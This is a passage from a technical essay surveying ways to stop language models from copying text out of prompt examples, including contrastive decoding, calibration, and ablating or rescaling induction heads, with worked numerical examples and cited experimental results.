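A rule that forbids exact matches still allows close variants. With n-gram blocking at *n* = 4, the model can't follow "Your kindness will" with "keep", but it can follow it with "help keep our members". The software then blocks "warm", so the model might choose "cosy" and write "Your kindness will help keep our members cosy all winter." No run of more than three words matches the sample, so a search for five-token matches would also miss the copying, though a reader who had seen the old letter would notice it.

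Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of rewording when they tried to stop models from reproducing their training data (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). They blocked any token that would complete a ten-token sequence common in the training text, then gave models the start of passages from that text. The filter made the continuations less similar to the originals, but some remained nearly identical, with a misspelled word, changed punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had its own filter for long matches with public code, produced similar near-copies.

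A model may be more likely to continue a passage it has memorised than a sentence that appeared once in its prompt. However, Chen and Wang saw the same effect with text from a prompt. In ten of their tasks, the model had to copy a fixed note of more than 25 tokens into every record of a table or list. Under DRY, the models added extra spaces to the later copies, which broke the match, and they scored zero on all ten tasks. Those models had been instructed to copy, so the experiment doesn't show how often such changes would occur in a letter.

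Concept induction heads may contribute to such rewording, because they can resume the sample's sentence as soon as a small change has broken the match. A test of any blocking rule should therefore also use a looser measure, such as the edit distance that Cai and colleagues used, or have a reader compare the drafts with the sample.

Users who cannot change the logits can still check the finished text. The charity's software could compare each draft with the old letter and request a new draft if the two share a long run of words outside the name and sign-off. Ippolito and colleagues call this approach retroactive censoring. If the model assigns the copied text a very high probability, however, every new draft may contain it.

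## Contrasting two prompts during decoding

A penalty on repeated text works only when the output matches earlier text, so it misses the reworded boiler sentence and the wrong "5" in the vowel prompt. Contrastive decoding doesn't depend on a match, because it chooses each token by the difference between two sets of logits, which can come from two models or from one model given two prompts. Weidmann and colleagues found that the two-model version increased repetition, but we can infer little from this about the two-prompt version, because there the user decides how the prompts differ.

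At each step the software runs the model on the real prompt and on a second prompt, each followed by the draft so far. It then computes a new score for every token:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,(z-z^-)$$

Here *z* is the token's logit after the real prompt, *z*⁻ is its logit after the second prompt, and α sets the strength of the contrast. The contrast raises a token's score if the real prompt makes the token more likely than the second prompt does.

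Suppose the vowel prompt gives a logit of 2.0 to the copied answer, "5", and 1.6 to the right answer, "3". With α = 1, the result depends entirely on the second prompt.

| Second prompt | Its logits for "5" and "3" | New score of "5" | New score of "3" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | – | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Same example answers, mismatched words | 2.0 and 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3 |
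| No examples | −1.0 and 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 5 |

With mismatched words, the second prompt makes copying as likely as the real one does, so "5" gains nothing. But it no longer shows how to count vowels, so "3" gains 1.0. If the second prompt has no examples, it contains nothing to copy, and "5" becomes unlikely under it. The rule then amplifies the copying as if it were useful information from the examples.

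We can state the condition in general. Let *d* be the copied answer's lead over the right one after the real prompt, and *d*⁻ its lead after the second prompt. The lead after contrasting is *d* − α(*d*⁻ − *d*), so the right answer wins only if *d*⁻ is larger than *d* and

$$\alpha>\frac{d}{d^- - d}$$

With mismatched words, the leads are 0.4 and 1.4, so any α above 0.4 is enough to prevent the copying. With no examples, *d*⁻ is −1.5, so increasing α makes the copying worse.

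### Keeping the answers and changing the inputs

*Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context contrastive decoding, which uses a second prompt with mismatched examples. For each example, the software picks a different label at random and replaces the input with one that has that label, while keeping the original label. A positive film review labelled "positive" becomes a negative review labelled "positive".

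The second prompt therefore has the same labels in the same order. Models tend to favour labels that are common in the prompt or near its end. If both prompts produce the same bias, the subtraction doesn't amplify it. Changing the labels instead would give the second prompt a different bias.

Peng and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on seven classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews or whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had 16 examples, and α was 1. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. More than half of the gain came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where Qwen2 1.5B improved from 72.3% to 86.0%. On the other six tasks, the gain averaged about one point.

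They also compared three kinds of second prompt on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Second prompt | Accuracy with random examples | Accuracy with examples similar to the question |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Mismatched inputs | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Changed labels | 77.3% | 80.0% |
| No examples | 73.0% | 76.5% |

The order matches the worked example above. However, choosing similar examples without any contrast did better than contrasting with random ones, and it doesn't require running the model a second time.

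Peng and colleagues measured only accuracy, and counting copying errors would have added little on these tasks. Sixteen examples usually include every possible label, so almost any wrong answer would match an example's label and count as a copying error under Ali and colleagues' definition. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model copied less or just classified better.

The method may also work less well on the vowel prompt. A mismatched version might read "Banana → 2, Dog → 5, Octopus →". An induction head that matches only the arrow will raise the logits of 2 and 5 equally in both prompts, so the subtraction will not change them. But a head that looks for similar inputs may attend to "Dolphin", another sea animal, and raise the logit of 2. "Dolphin" is missing from the mismatched prompt, so the head raises that logit less there, and contrasting the prompts makes the copied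 2 more likely. With film reviews, an answer copied from a similar example is more likely to be right, which may be part of the reason the method helps with classification.

Mismatched or wrong examples can also make a poor second prompt, because if they help with the task nearly as much as the real examples do, there is little difference to amplify. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, filled a second prompt with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, contrasting with this prompt raised accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%, whereas contrasting with a much smaller model raised it to 56.8%. A model given only the wrong solutions as examples still solved 41.3% of the problems, compared with 13.5% when the examples contained no reasoning.

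### Removing the examples

Context-aware decoding uses the same formula but leaves the context out of the second prompt. Shi, Han and colleagues designed it in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) for models that ignore a document in favour of their training data. Given an article stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that Argentina had won two. Subtracting the logits computed without the article weakens the answer learned in training and strengthens the one in the article.

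It works well for this purpose. In one test, the model had to repeat a false answer named in each passage. The accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 9.6% to 37.7% with α = 1. On news summaries, a measure of factual consistency with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8 with α = 0.5.

In both tasks, the model does better by taking its answer from the prompt, which is what the charity is trying to prevent. If the context is the old letter, the boiler sentence is far more likely with the letter than without it, so context-aware decoding will make that sentence even more likely. The method suits tasks that require copying, such as quoting a contract.

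Making α negative can reduce copying, but it also weakens the examples' influence on which task the model performs. In the vowel example, α = −0.5 averages the logits with and without examples, so the copied "5" falls to 0.5 and the correct "3" falls to 1.05, which puts "3" ahead. But without the examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be a vowel count. If "eight", the number of an octopus's arms, has a logit of 0 with the examples and 3 without them, its average is 1.5 and it ranks first. At α = −1 the examples have no effect, and below −1 the model moves away from the answers they favoured.

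Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested a reversal of this last kind on text that a model had memorised in training. The software searches a collection of protected articles for one that resembles the prompt, runs the model with that article as context, and subtracts the resulting logits from the ordinary ones. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news articles, gave it the opening of each, and compared its continuations with the originals on eight measures of similarity. Reversed decoding produced less similar text than a randomly chosen rival method 41.7% of the time. The rate was 19.6% for the unmodified model and 54.1% for a plain instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text.

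The reversal also suppressed facts. When the software found the relevant article every time, the model's word-overlap score on questions about the articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7. The article made the correct answers more likely, so subtracting its influence made them less likely. Subtracting the influence of the old letter could also suppress the charity's name and sign-off. The charity also couldn't use the letter as an example, because this method needs a main prompt without the protected text.

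### Asking a question with no content

An older method keeps the examples in the second prompt and removes the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) give GPT-3 two labelled film reviews followed by "N/A" in place of the new review. An unbiased model would assign "Positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 assigned it 61.8%. The difference shows how much the examples and the model's own bias favour that label when there is no review to classify.

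The software then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". If the review's probabilities are 60% positive and 40% negative, the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. Dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms, so calibration ranks labels by *z* − *z*⁻. As α becomes very large, the general rule approaches the same ranking.

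Copying was part of the problem Zhao and colleagues wanted to solve. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four examples of a fact-completion task, such as stating where someone was born. The model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the right answer was among them in only 24.7% of cases, so at least a quarter of its answers were copying errors. It overused the answers from the last two examples about twice as much as those from the first two, so the order of the examples affects what a model copies.

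Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across the tasks and models. It takes little extra computation because the "N/A" result depends only on the examples, so the software can save it for later questions. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three inputs with no content, including an empty string.

A placeholder input such as "N/A" is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If the sentence and the question are both "N/A", the exact match biases the model towards predicting that they agree. Subtracting this bias distorts the answers to real questions.

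Zhao and colleagues calibrated only the first token of answers longer than a label, because on their tasks that token largely determined the rest. The first token of the charity's letter is "Dear", which needs no correction. To affect the boiler sentence, the software would have to repeat the comparison at every step.

The charity could build a second prompt by keeping the old letter and the instructions but replacing the notes about the new donor with "N/A". The boiler sentence should be about as likely after either prompt. Words about books should be more likely after the real prompt, so their logits would rise. The charity's name appears in both prompts, so its logit should barely change.

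### What contrasting costs

Contrasting two prompts at every step requires running the model twice for each token. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) puts the computation needed for context-aware decoding at twice that of ordinary generation, and the reversed version ran at 0.53 times normal speed in the test by Wei and colleagues. The software can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result, but this doesn't remove the second run for each new token.

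Like the penalties on repeated text, the method also needs access to the logits.

A good value of α for one contrast may be bad for another. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed between α = 1 and α = 2. O'Brien and Lewis contrasted the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with a small model and found a much narrower range of good values. Accuracy rose from 51.0% with ordinary decoding to 57.7% at a strength of 0.25, but fell to 44.6% at a strength of 1.

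Contrasting can also promote absurd tokens. Suppose some irrelevant word has a logit of −6 after the real prompt and −16 after the second. With α = 1 its score is −6 + 10 = 4, which beats both answers in the vowel example, though the model considered the word very unlikely after either prompt. To prevent this, the software applies a plausibility cut-off before it contrasts anything. It keeps a token *v* only if

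$$z_v\ge \max_u z_u+\ln c$$

which means that the token must have at least a fraction *c* of the top token's probability. O'Brien and Lewis set *c* to 0.1. In the vowel example the highest logit is 2.0 and ln 0.1 is about −2.3, so the threshold is −0.3. The right answer at 1.6 stays, and the irrelevant word goes.

The cut-off makes verbatim copying harder to prevent. If the model gives the next word of the boiler sentence a probability of 95%, as in the earlier example for DRY, another word needs at least 9.5% to remain a candidate. All the other words share only 5%, so none qualifies and the model must copy. Allowing another word would require a lower *c*, which increases the risk of absurd tokens.

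Even then, the contrast might need to be very strong. Suppose the copied word has a probability of 95% and a suitable alternative has 3%, while the second prompt gives them 98% and 1%. The copied word leads by about 3.5 and 4.6 logits, respectively, so by the formula above α would have to exceed 3 for the alternative to become more likely. Contrasting two prompts looks more promising for close decisions, such as how to begin a sentence, than for stopping a copied sentence halfway through.

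### Contrasting only where it is needed

Some recent methods vary the strength of the contrast from step to step. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one, AdaCAD, which sets the strength according to how much the model's predictions differ with and without the context. This could be harmful if the context is a letter the model is copying, because the predictions may differ most where the letter supplies the next word.

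*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast only where the model's prediction is unusually uncertain compared with its recent steps. The second context is the same text with some of the words the model predicted most confidently replaced by a meaningless placeholder. The model's predictions from this altered text are vaguer, and subtracting them sharpens its predictions from the original. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. On two of the sets, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers also became much shorter.

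This design doesn't change steps where the model is confident, so it should do little damage to names and quotations. But a model is usually confident once it is partway through a copied sentence, so the method would have to stop the copying within the first few words. The placeholders also replace only the model's own reasoning, so any examples stay the same in both contexts. Reducing copying from the examples would require a different second context.

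Another approach is to check the answer first and use contrast only if something is wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Accept or Repair* after finding that contrast can spoil good answers. They tested six models on questions about passages, some of which contradicted what the models had learned in training. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on the contradictory passages but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones, where it turned 12.2% of correct answers into errors. Asked how many games in a row a basketball team had won, a model correctly answered "111", but with context-aware decoding it answered "two", apparently because the passage also mentioned the team's "two longest winning streaks".

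Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers normally, and the software accepts the answer if its words appear in the passage.
2. If they don't, the software tries up to two new answers, each with a different contrasting prompt.
3. It rejects a new answer that merely repeats what the model says without the passage, if the passage favours something else.

The procedure raised the score by 12.5 points on contradictory passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. It turned only four of 24,639 initially correct answers to ordinary questions into incorrect ones. It processed 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

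The first check accepts an answer because it appears in the prompt, so the charity would have to reverse it and reject drafts that copy from the prompt. Its software could compare each finished draft with the old letter and use contrastive decoding only for drafts that fail this check. This would leave most good drafts unchanged. The reversed check is less useful for the vowel prompt, because the answer "5" matches an example whether it is right or wrong.

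### Long text

Nobody has published a test of whether contrasting two prompts reduces verbatim copying of an example in a long answer. Peng and colleagues say they did not explore text generation, and Lee and colleagues tested nothing longer than a sentence.

Some tests use longer outputs, but for other purposes. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) contrasts contexts during reasoning of up to 3,072 tokens. The negative context introduces the answer as an example of wrong reasoning, so the contrast targets the quality of the reasoning rather than the wording of an earlier text.

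O'Brien and Lewis measured copying in 26,000 sampled solutions to mathematics problems. Contrasting a large model with a small one reduced the overlap between the solutions and the prompt, while the solutions' average length stayed at about 215 characters. This is fairly direct evidence that a contrast can reduce copying from a prompt. However, they contrasted two models rather than two prompts, and they measured overlap in single tokens and short sequences, not copied sentences.

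The closest test of a two-prompt contrast on long text is again about memorised text. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) gave large models the openings of well-known novels and let them continue for up to 200 tokens. As a baseline, they used the reversed method that Wei and colleagues had tested, with strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. They judged each method by how far it closed the gap in copying between the large model and a smaller one trained only on openly licensed text.

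The reversed method closed at least 75% of the gap in four of six comparisons, but the quality of the text fell. With Llama 3.1 70B, its best fluency score at that level of protection was 3.38 out of 5, and 37% of the claims in its biographies were supported by evidence. Anchored decoding, which keeps the large model's predictions close to those of the smaller one, scored 4.02 for fluency, and 53% of its claims were supported. It was also only 1.1 times slower than ordinary generation, while the reversed method was 2.0 times slower.

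Like other results on memorised text, this one may not carry over to examples in a prompt. A direct test would give a model the charity's old letter and compare ordinary drafts with drafts made using each kind of second prompt. As with any other fix, the test would need to check for both exact and reworded copying, and it would use an unrelated second prompt as the random control.

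## Switching off or weakening the heads that copy

Contrasting two prompts corrects a model's scores after the model has computed them. If the model's weights can be downloaded, a researcher can intervene earlier by changing the output of the attention heads that raise the copied token's logit. Software makes this change while the model runs, so it is easy to undo. This could suit the charity, because it might reduce the boiler sentence's influence even where the model would have been very confident. But the same heads may also copy the charity's name, and researchers disagree about how much else they do.

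### Choosing and disabling the heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use a fairly standard procedure:

1. Generate 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common 4%, and repeat the sequence four times.
2. Compute every head's prefix-matching score on this text, and average it over five such sequences.
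3. Rank the heads and disable the top 1% or 3%.
4. Disable the same number of random heads in the same layers, for comparison.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% scored 0.3 or higher, and the scores went up to 0.98.

The cut-off is a matter of judgement. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed percentage with a rule:

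$$K=\max(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},K_{0.1}),K_{0.3})$$

*K* is the number of heads to count as induction heads. *K*₀.₁ and *K*₀.₃ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3, and *K*-elbow is the rank at which the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply. If the bend comes at the 12th head, 40 heads score above 0.1 and 18 score above 0.3, the rule sets *K* to 18. The rule adapts to each model but still depends only on attention.

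There are four common ways to disable or weaken a head.

| Method | What the software does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Replaces the head's output with zeros | Can disrupt later layers |
| Mean ablation | Replaces the output with its average over ordinary text | Depends on the text used for the average |
| Blocking the attention pattern | Stops the head from attending to the tokens it would copy | Sends the attention to other positions |
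| Rescaling | Multiplies the output by a number such as 0.5 | Needs tuning |

Suppose one number in a head's output averages 5 on ordinary text and rises to 7 when the head is copying. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which removes only the part specific to copying. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which may disrupt later layers if they work properly only when the number is near 5. A fall in accuracy after zero ablation could therefore come from this disruption rather than from the loss of copying.

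Blocking the pattern is the most selective method. The software sets the head's score for a forbidden position to minus infinity before it turns the scores into weights, so the position gets no weight. The charity could block only the positions of the boiler sentences and still let the heads copy the name and sign-off. There seems to be no published test of this, and other heads could still copy the old wording.

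### Removing heads that copy wrong answers

The most encouraging result comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models classification tasks in which every example was mislabelled in a consistent way. In a news task, for instance, every business story might be labelled "Science". Across 14 datasets, GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy when the examples had correct labels and 37.4% when they had wrong ones.

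Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of examples similar to the question. They did not use repeated random text. Their score for each head was

$$\text{score}=\sum_{\text{same class}}A_i-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}}A_i$$

where *A* with the subscript *i* is the weight that the head gives to the label of example *i*, and *L* is the number of possible labels. Suppose the examples wrongly label vegetables as "sport" and the question is "beet". A head that gives a total weight of 0.6 to the labels after vegetables and 0.2 to the labels after other things, with three possible labels, scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

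Setting the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels, with only a small loss of accuracy when the labels were right. Zeroing five random heads barely helped, and sometimes widened the gap. The researchers had chosen the five heads using a single toy task, sorting objects into plants, sports and animals, so the effect carried over to other tasks.

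On the toy task, the outputs of the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. This is strong evidence that a few heads can carry an example's answer into the model's output.

The result with wrong labels is weaker evidence that removing these heads makes a model better at learning a task. Models can often classify news or film reviews fairly well with no examples, so they can lose some of what the examples teach and still do well. The wrong labels also followed a rule, so a model that calls business stories "Science" has imitated the prompt correctly. In the vowel-counting task, a model that answers "5" for "Octopus" has missed the rule that the examples show. To get the count right, it would have to work out the task from the examples without copying their answers.

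The benefit also varied between models. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed all the attention heads in the later layers of GPT-J, accuracy on prompts with wrongly labelled examples rose from 37.4% to 47.6%. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, it fell slightly, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

### Damage to learning from examples

Crosbie and Shutova found far more harm, using tasks that a model could hardly do without the examples. In one, the model had to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. In another, "Foo" might mean a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B after mean ablation.

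| Task | Examples | Full model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 10 | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

On the letter task, removing about 10 of the model's 1,024 heads eliminated most of what it had learned from the examples, and removing about 31 left it close to guessing. The comparison with random heads rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that removing any heads from those layers would have the same effect.

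The examples in the two-label word task never contained the same pair of categories in the same words as the question. If the question was "mango shark", no example said "mango monkey". The heads must therefore have contributed to some looser kind of matching, as Olsson and colleagues suspected, and not just to repeating exact sequences.

However, the answers to all these tasks are in the prompt. A model can learn to write "Foo" only from the examples, so the tasks require copying a label even when they also require recognising an abstract pattern. Accuracy could have fallen because the model lost the ability to recognise the pattern, to produce the label, or both. The fall is clear evidence that ablation harms copying the tasks need, but it doesn't establish how much ablation would harm a task such as naming capitals, where the answer isn't in the prompt.

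Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks with familiar labels. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama 3 8B reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, removing the same share of top heads reduced it by 113%, meaning the model did worse with ten examples than with none. But on hate speech detection, removing the top heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

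In Llama 3 8B, blocking the attention pattern in the top 1% of heads did about as much damage as removing those heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more damage. With 3% of heads affected, accuracy on the repeated-letter task fell from 88.1% to 72.5% after removal and to 61.2% after blocking. One possible reason is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a blocked head still attends somewhere and may add misleading information, while a removed head would add only its average. For the charity, this means that blocking a few positions is not necessarily gentler than removing heads.

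### What the model writes when it cannot copy exactly

Translation and similar tasks test something closer to abstractive learning. Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words and the first nine entries of a second list, then asked for the tenth. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the words in the first. They ranked heads by how much each raised the probability of copying a random token, then replaced the outputs of the top heads with their averages over 1,024 documents.

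In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, switching off the heads that copy individual tokens destroyed the copying of nonsense tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms largely intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words using the heads that copy whole words. In Pythia 6.9B, the same ablation also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that Pythia's token-copying and word-copying routes may not have fully separated, since it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion.

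In a test of what models would write without exact copying, each model received a sentence from a novel twice and then continued the text. The sentence begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and then describes borrowing light from a poet's "fiery orb". Without ablation, Llama 2 copied the sentence word for word. With 32 heads ablated, it wrote that the narrator had reread "my comments on his lines" and had many times borrowed "from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light".

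The model reworded the text and stayed fluent, but it kept "a kind of opalescent light" from the original, and that phrase is long enough to count as a match under the five-token threshold. The new sentence also keeps almost all of the original meaning, so if the charity's sentence about a boiler were reworded this way, it would still be wrong for a donor who gave books.

Other models departed further from the original. OLMo 2 changed the meaning by having the narrator reread the poet's lines instead of the comments on them. Pythia left out the light and the orb and wrote that the comments were, in general, true. Pythia stayed much closer to the original when only 16 heads were ablated and it was given more of the sentence to start from.

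The ablation also damaged text that should stay the same. When the models had to copy a short piece of Python code, all of them rewrote it, and only Llama 3 8B produced code that did the same job. Given a numbered list of words to copy, Llama 3 8B kept the words but lost the numbers, Llama 2 began writing sentences containing the words, and OLMo 2 and Pythia copied none of them. A charity that used this method could lose the layout of its letter along with the boiler sentence.

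These are single outputs, chosen as illustrations. The prompt also strongly encouraged copying, because it contained the passage twice and gave the models nothing new to write about. An ablation that turns copying into paraphrase under those conditions might have a larger effect on a letter whose prompt encourages copying less, but Feucht and colleagues did not test that case.

### Why the experiments disagree

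The studies disagree partly because they chose heads differently. Halawi and colleagues selected heads that attend to labels, Crosbie and Shutova selected those that attend to the next token in repeated random text, and Feucht and colleagues selected those with a measured effect on copying. In Llama 2, the last two measures had a correlation of 0.63, so the attention score accounts for about 40% of the variation in a head's effect.

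None of these criteria measures whether a head causes unwanted copying. Suppose the charity's tester switches off three heads, one at a time, and records how much the probability of copying falls.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Fall for the boiler sentence | Fall for the charity's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 points | 30 points |
| B | 0.6 | 25 points | 3 points |
| C | 0.2 | 15 points | 1 point |

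Removing heads in order of score would start with head A and lose the name for almost no benefit. Ranking them by the difference between the last two columns would select B and C for removal. If whatever copies the sentence also copies the name, no heads will look like B or C, and ablating whole heads cannot solve the charity's problem. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for text copied from a worked example.

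If two heads can each copy the sentence, removing either one alone may change nothing, so testing heads one at a time can make both look harmless. Halawi and colleagues found that removing 15, 35 or 75 heads improved the toy task further than removing five, so the first five had not done all the copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a related finding by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order from the lowest copying score to the highest. The model's total capacity to copy fell almost steadily from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute a little. A tester should therefore remove the chosen heads together as well as one by one.

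Some heads also serve more than one function. Feucht and colleagues found that in both Llama models, the head with the strongest effect on copying whole words was also by far the strongest function-vector head. Removing it to stop the model from paraphrasing the boiler sentence would probably make the model worse at recognizing the task. This overlap may explain some of the damage Crosbie and Shutova saw, since Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores.

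The effect of removing heads also depends on the task. Performance fell only slightly on correctly labelled film reviews in GPT-J, where the model could partly work out the answer without examples. It fell a great deal on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, where the answer depended entirely on the examples. The charity's letter is between these cases, because any capable model can write a thank-you letter without an example, but only the example shows it the charity's layout and tone.

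### Do the same heads support useful generalisation?

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) argue in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* that heads that copy false answers may also help a model follow unfamiliar rules, which is a more basic objection to removing them.

Ye and colleagues' main task is off-by-one addition. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model should answer "3+3=" with 7. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they found six heads that contribute to this. At the final equals sign, the heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as the heads found by Halawi and colleagues attend to labels, but they write a change to the answer instead of a copy. In one test, Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a run on a prompt such as "2=2, 3=". One head promoted the number one higher, another suppressed the number itself, and another suppressed the number one lower. Together, the heads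 raised the logit of 4.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six heads with those from an ordinary addition prompt, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the correct ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The same six heads also contributed to a letter cipher, to multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, and to addition in base 8.

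Wrong labels and unfamiliar rules both produce examples whose answers the model would not have predicted, so a method that makes the model ignore surprising answers will make it ignore some instructions as well as some mistakes. For example, if the charity's old letters always put the date at the bottom, the model needs to follow that pattern even though it would normally put the date at the top.

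The results for base 8 allow a rough test of how strong the evidence for harm is. Ye and colleagues separated the sums into three kinds and ran 100 prompts of each.

| Kind of sum | Share of sums | Right with all heads | Right without the six heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary base-10 answer is also right | 56% | 93% | 100% |
| Both digits need changing | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Only the last digit needs changing | 23% | 14% | 0% |

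The shares are estimates that assume each number's last digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. With these shares, overall accuracy falls from about 59% to 56%. The heads supply the few right answers that need an adjustment, but they also spoil some answers that don't need one. The objection is therefore correct for base 8, but the loss is small, mainly because the model had hardly learned the rule. The loss was complete for off-by-one addition, which the model had learned well.

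The argument also has a gap because Ye and colleagues did not remove the heads that Halawi and colleagues had found, and the two teams mostly studied different models. The heads that Ye and colleagues found write a change that depends on the sum, so a search for heads that promote the answers they attend to might not select them. A search based only on attention to earlier answers probably would select them. Replacing the heads' outputs was also a stronger intervention than zeroing them, since the new outputs came from a prompt that supported ordinary addition.

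In the missing experiment, a researcher would use a single model, choose heads by their effect on copied answers, remove them, and then test off-by-one addition with prompts in which no example has the same answer as the test question. If copying errors fell and accuracy did not, the objection would not apply to those heads. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to assume that removing heads is riskier when the examples teach something the model would not otherwise do.

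### Turning the heads down as the text grows

Rescaling the heads might reduce copying while keeping some of what they do. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that progressively weakens induction heads as the model writes. They designed it for repetition loops, which they theorize begin when the output of these heads outweighs that of the rest of the model.

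They first measure each head's causal importance. They run the model on a sequence that allows copying, then on a corrupted version in which a random token replaces the one to be copied. They then run the corrupted version again with one head's output taken from the first run:

$$I=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each ℓ is the logit of the token that should be copied. If this logit is 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 4 after the head's output is restored, the head's importance is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. The top 2% of heads count as induction heads.

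The toxicity ratio at step *t* is the share of total importance that belongs to those heads:

$$\tau_t=\frac{\sum_{\text{induction heads}}|I|}{\sum_{\text{all heads}}|I|}$$

Wang and colleagues call the heads toxic when the ratio reaches 0.65. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the ratio rose sharply when the model had to repeat a word many times but stayed fairly low on two multiple-choice exams.

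The remedy, called descaling, divides the output of every induction head by log(*t* + *c*), with *c* set to 2. It doesn't use the ratio. With natural logarithms, the heads keep the following share of their strength.

| Generated token | Strength kept |
|---|---|
| 1st | 91% |
| 10th | 40% |
| 100th | 22% |
| 500th | 16% |

This schedule suits loops, which do more damage the longer they run. It does almost nothing for the vowel prompt, because the copied "5" would be the first token generated. In the charity's letter, it would weaken the copying of the boiler sentence if that came after the first line or two, but it would weaken the copying of the sign-off even more, because the schedule depends only on position.

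The results are hard to interpret even for loops. Wang and colleagues asked the model to repeat a word up to 512 times, and report that with descaling it followed the requested counts accurately. But in their comparison of scaling rules, when the request was 512, the final count was only 118.9 for the logarithmic rule, which they prefer, and 186.7 for a rule that divides by *t*. Halving the heads' output throughout failed to stop the runaway repetition.

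Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It rose only from 2.21 to 2.25 with the logarithmic rule, so fluency probably suffered little. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few wrong names would hardly change it. They acknowledge that weakening induction heads could harm in-context learning, but they report no accuracy figures for tasks with examples and no comparison with weakening random heads. The paper was later withdrawn, which is another reason for caution, although the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the paper's theory.

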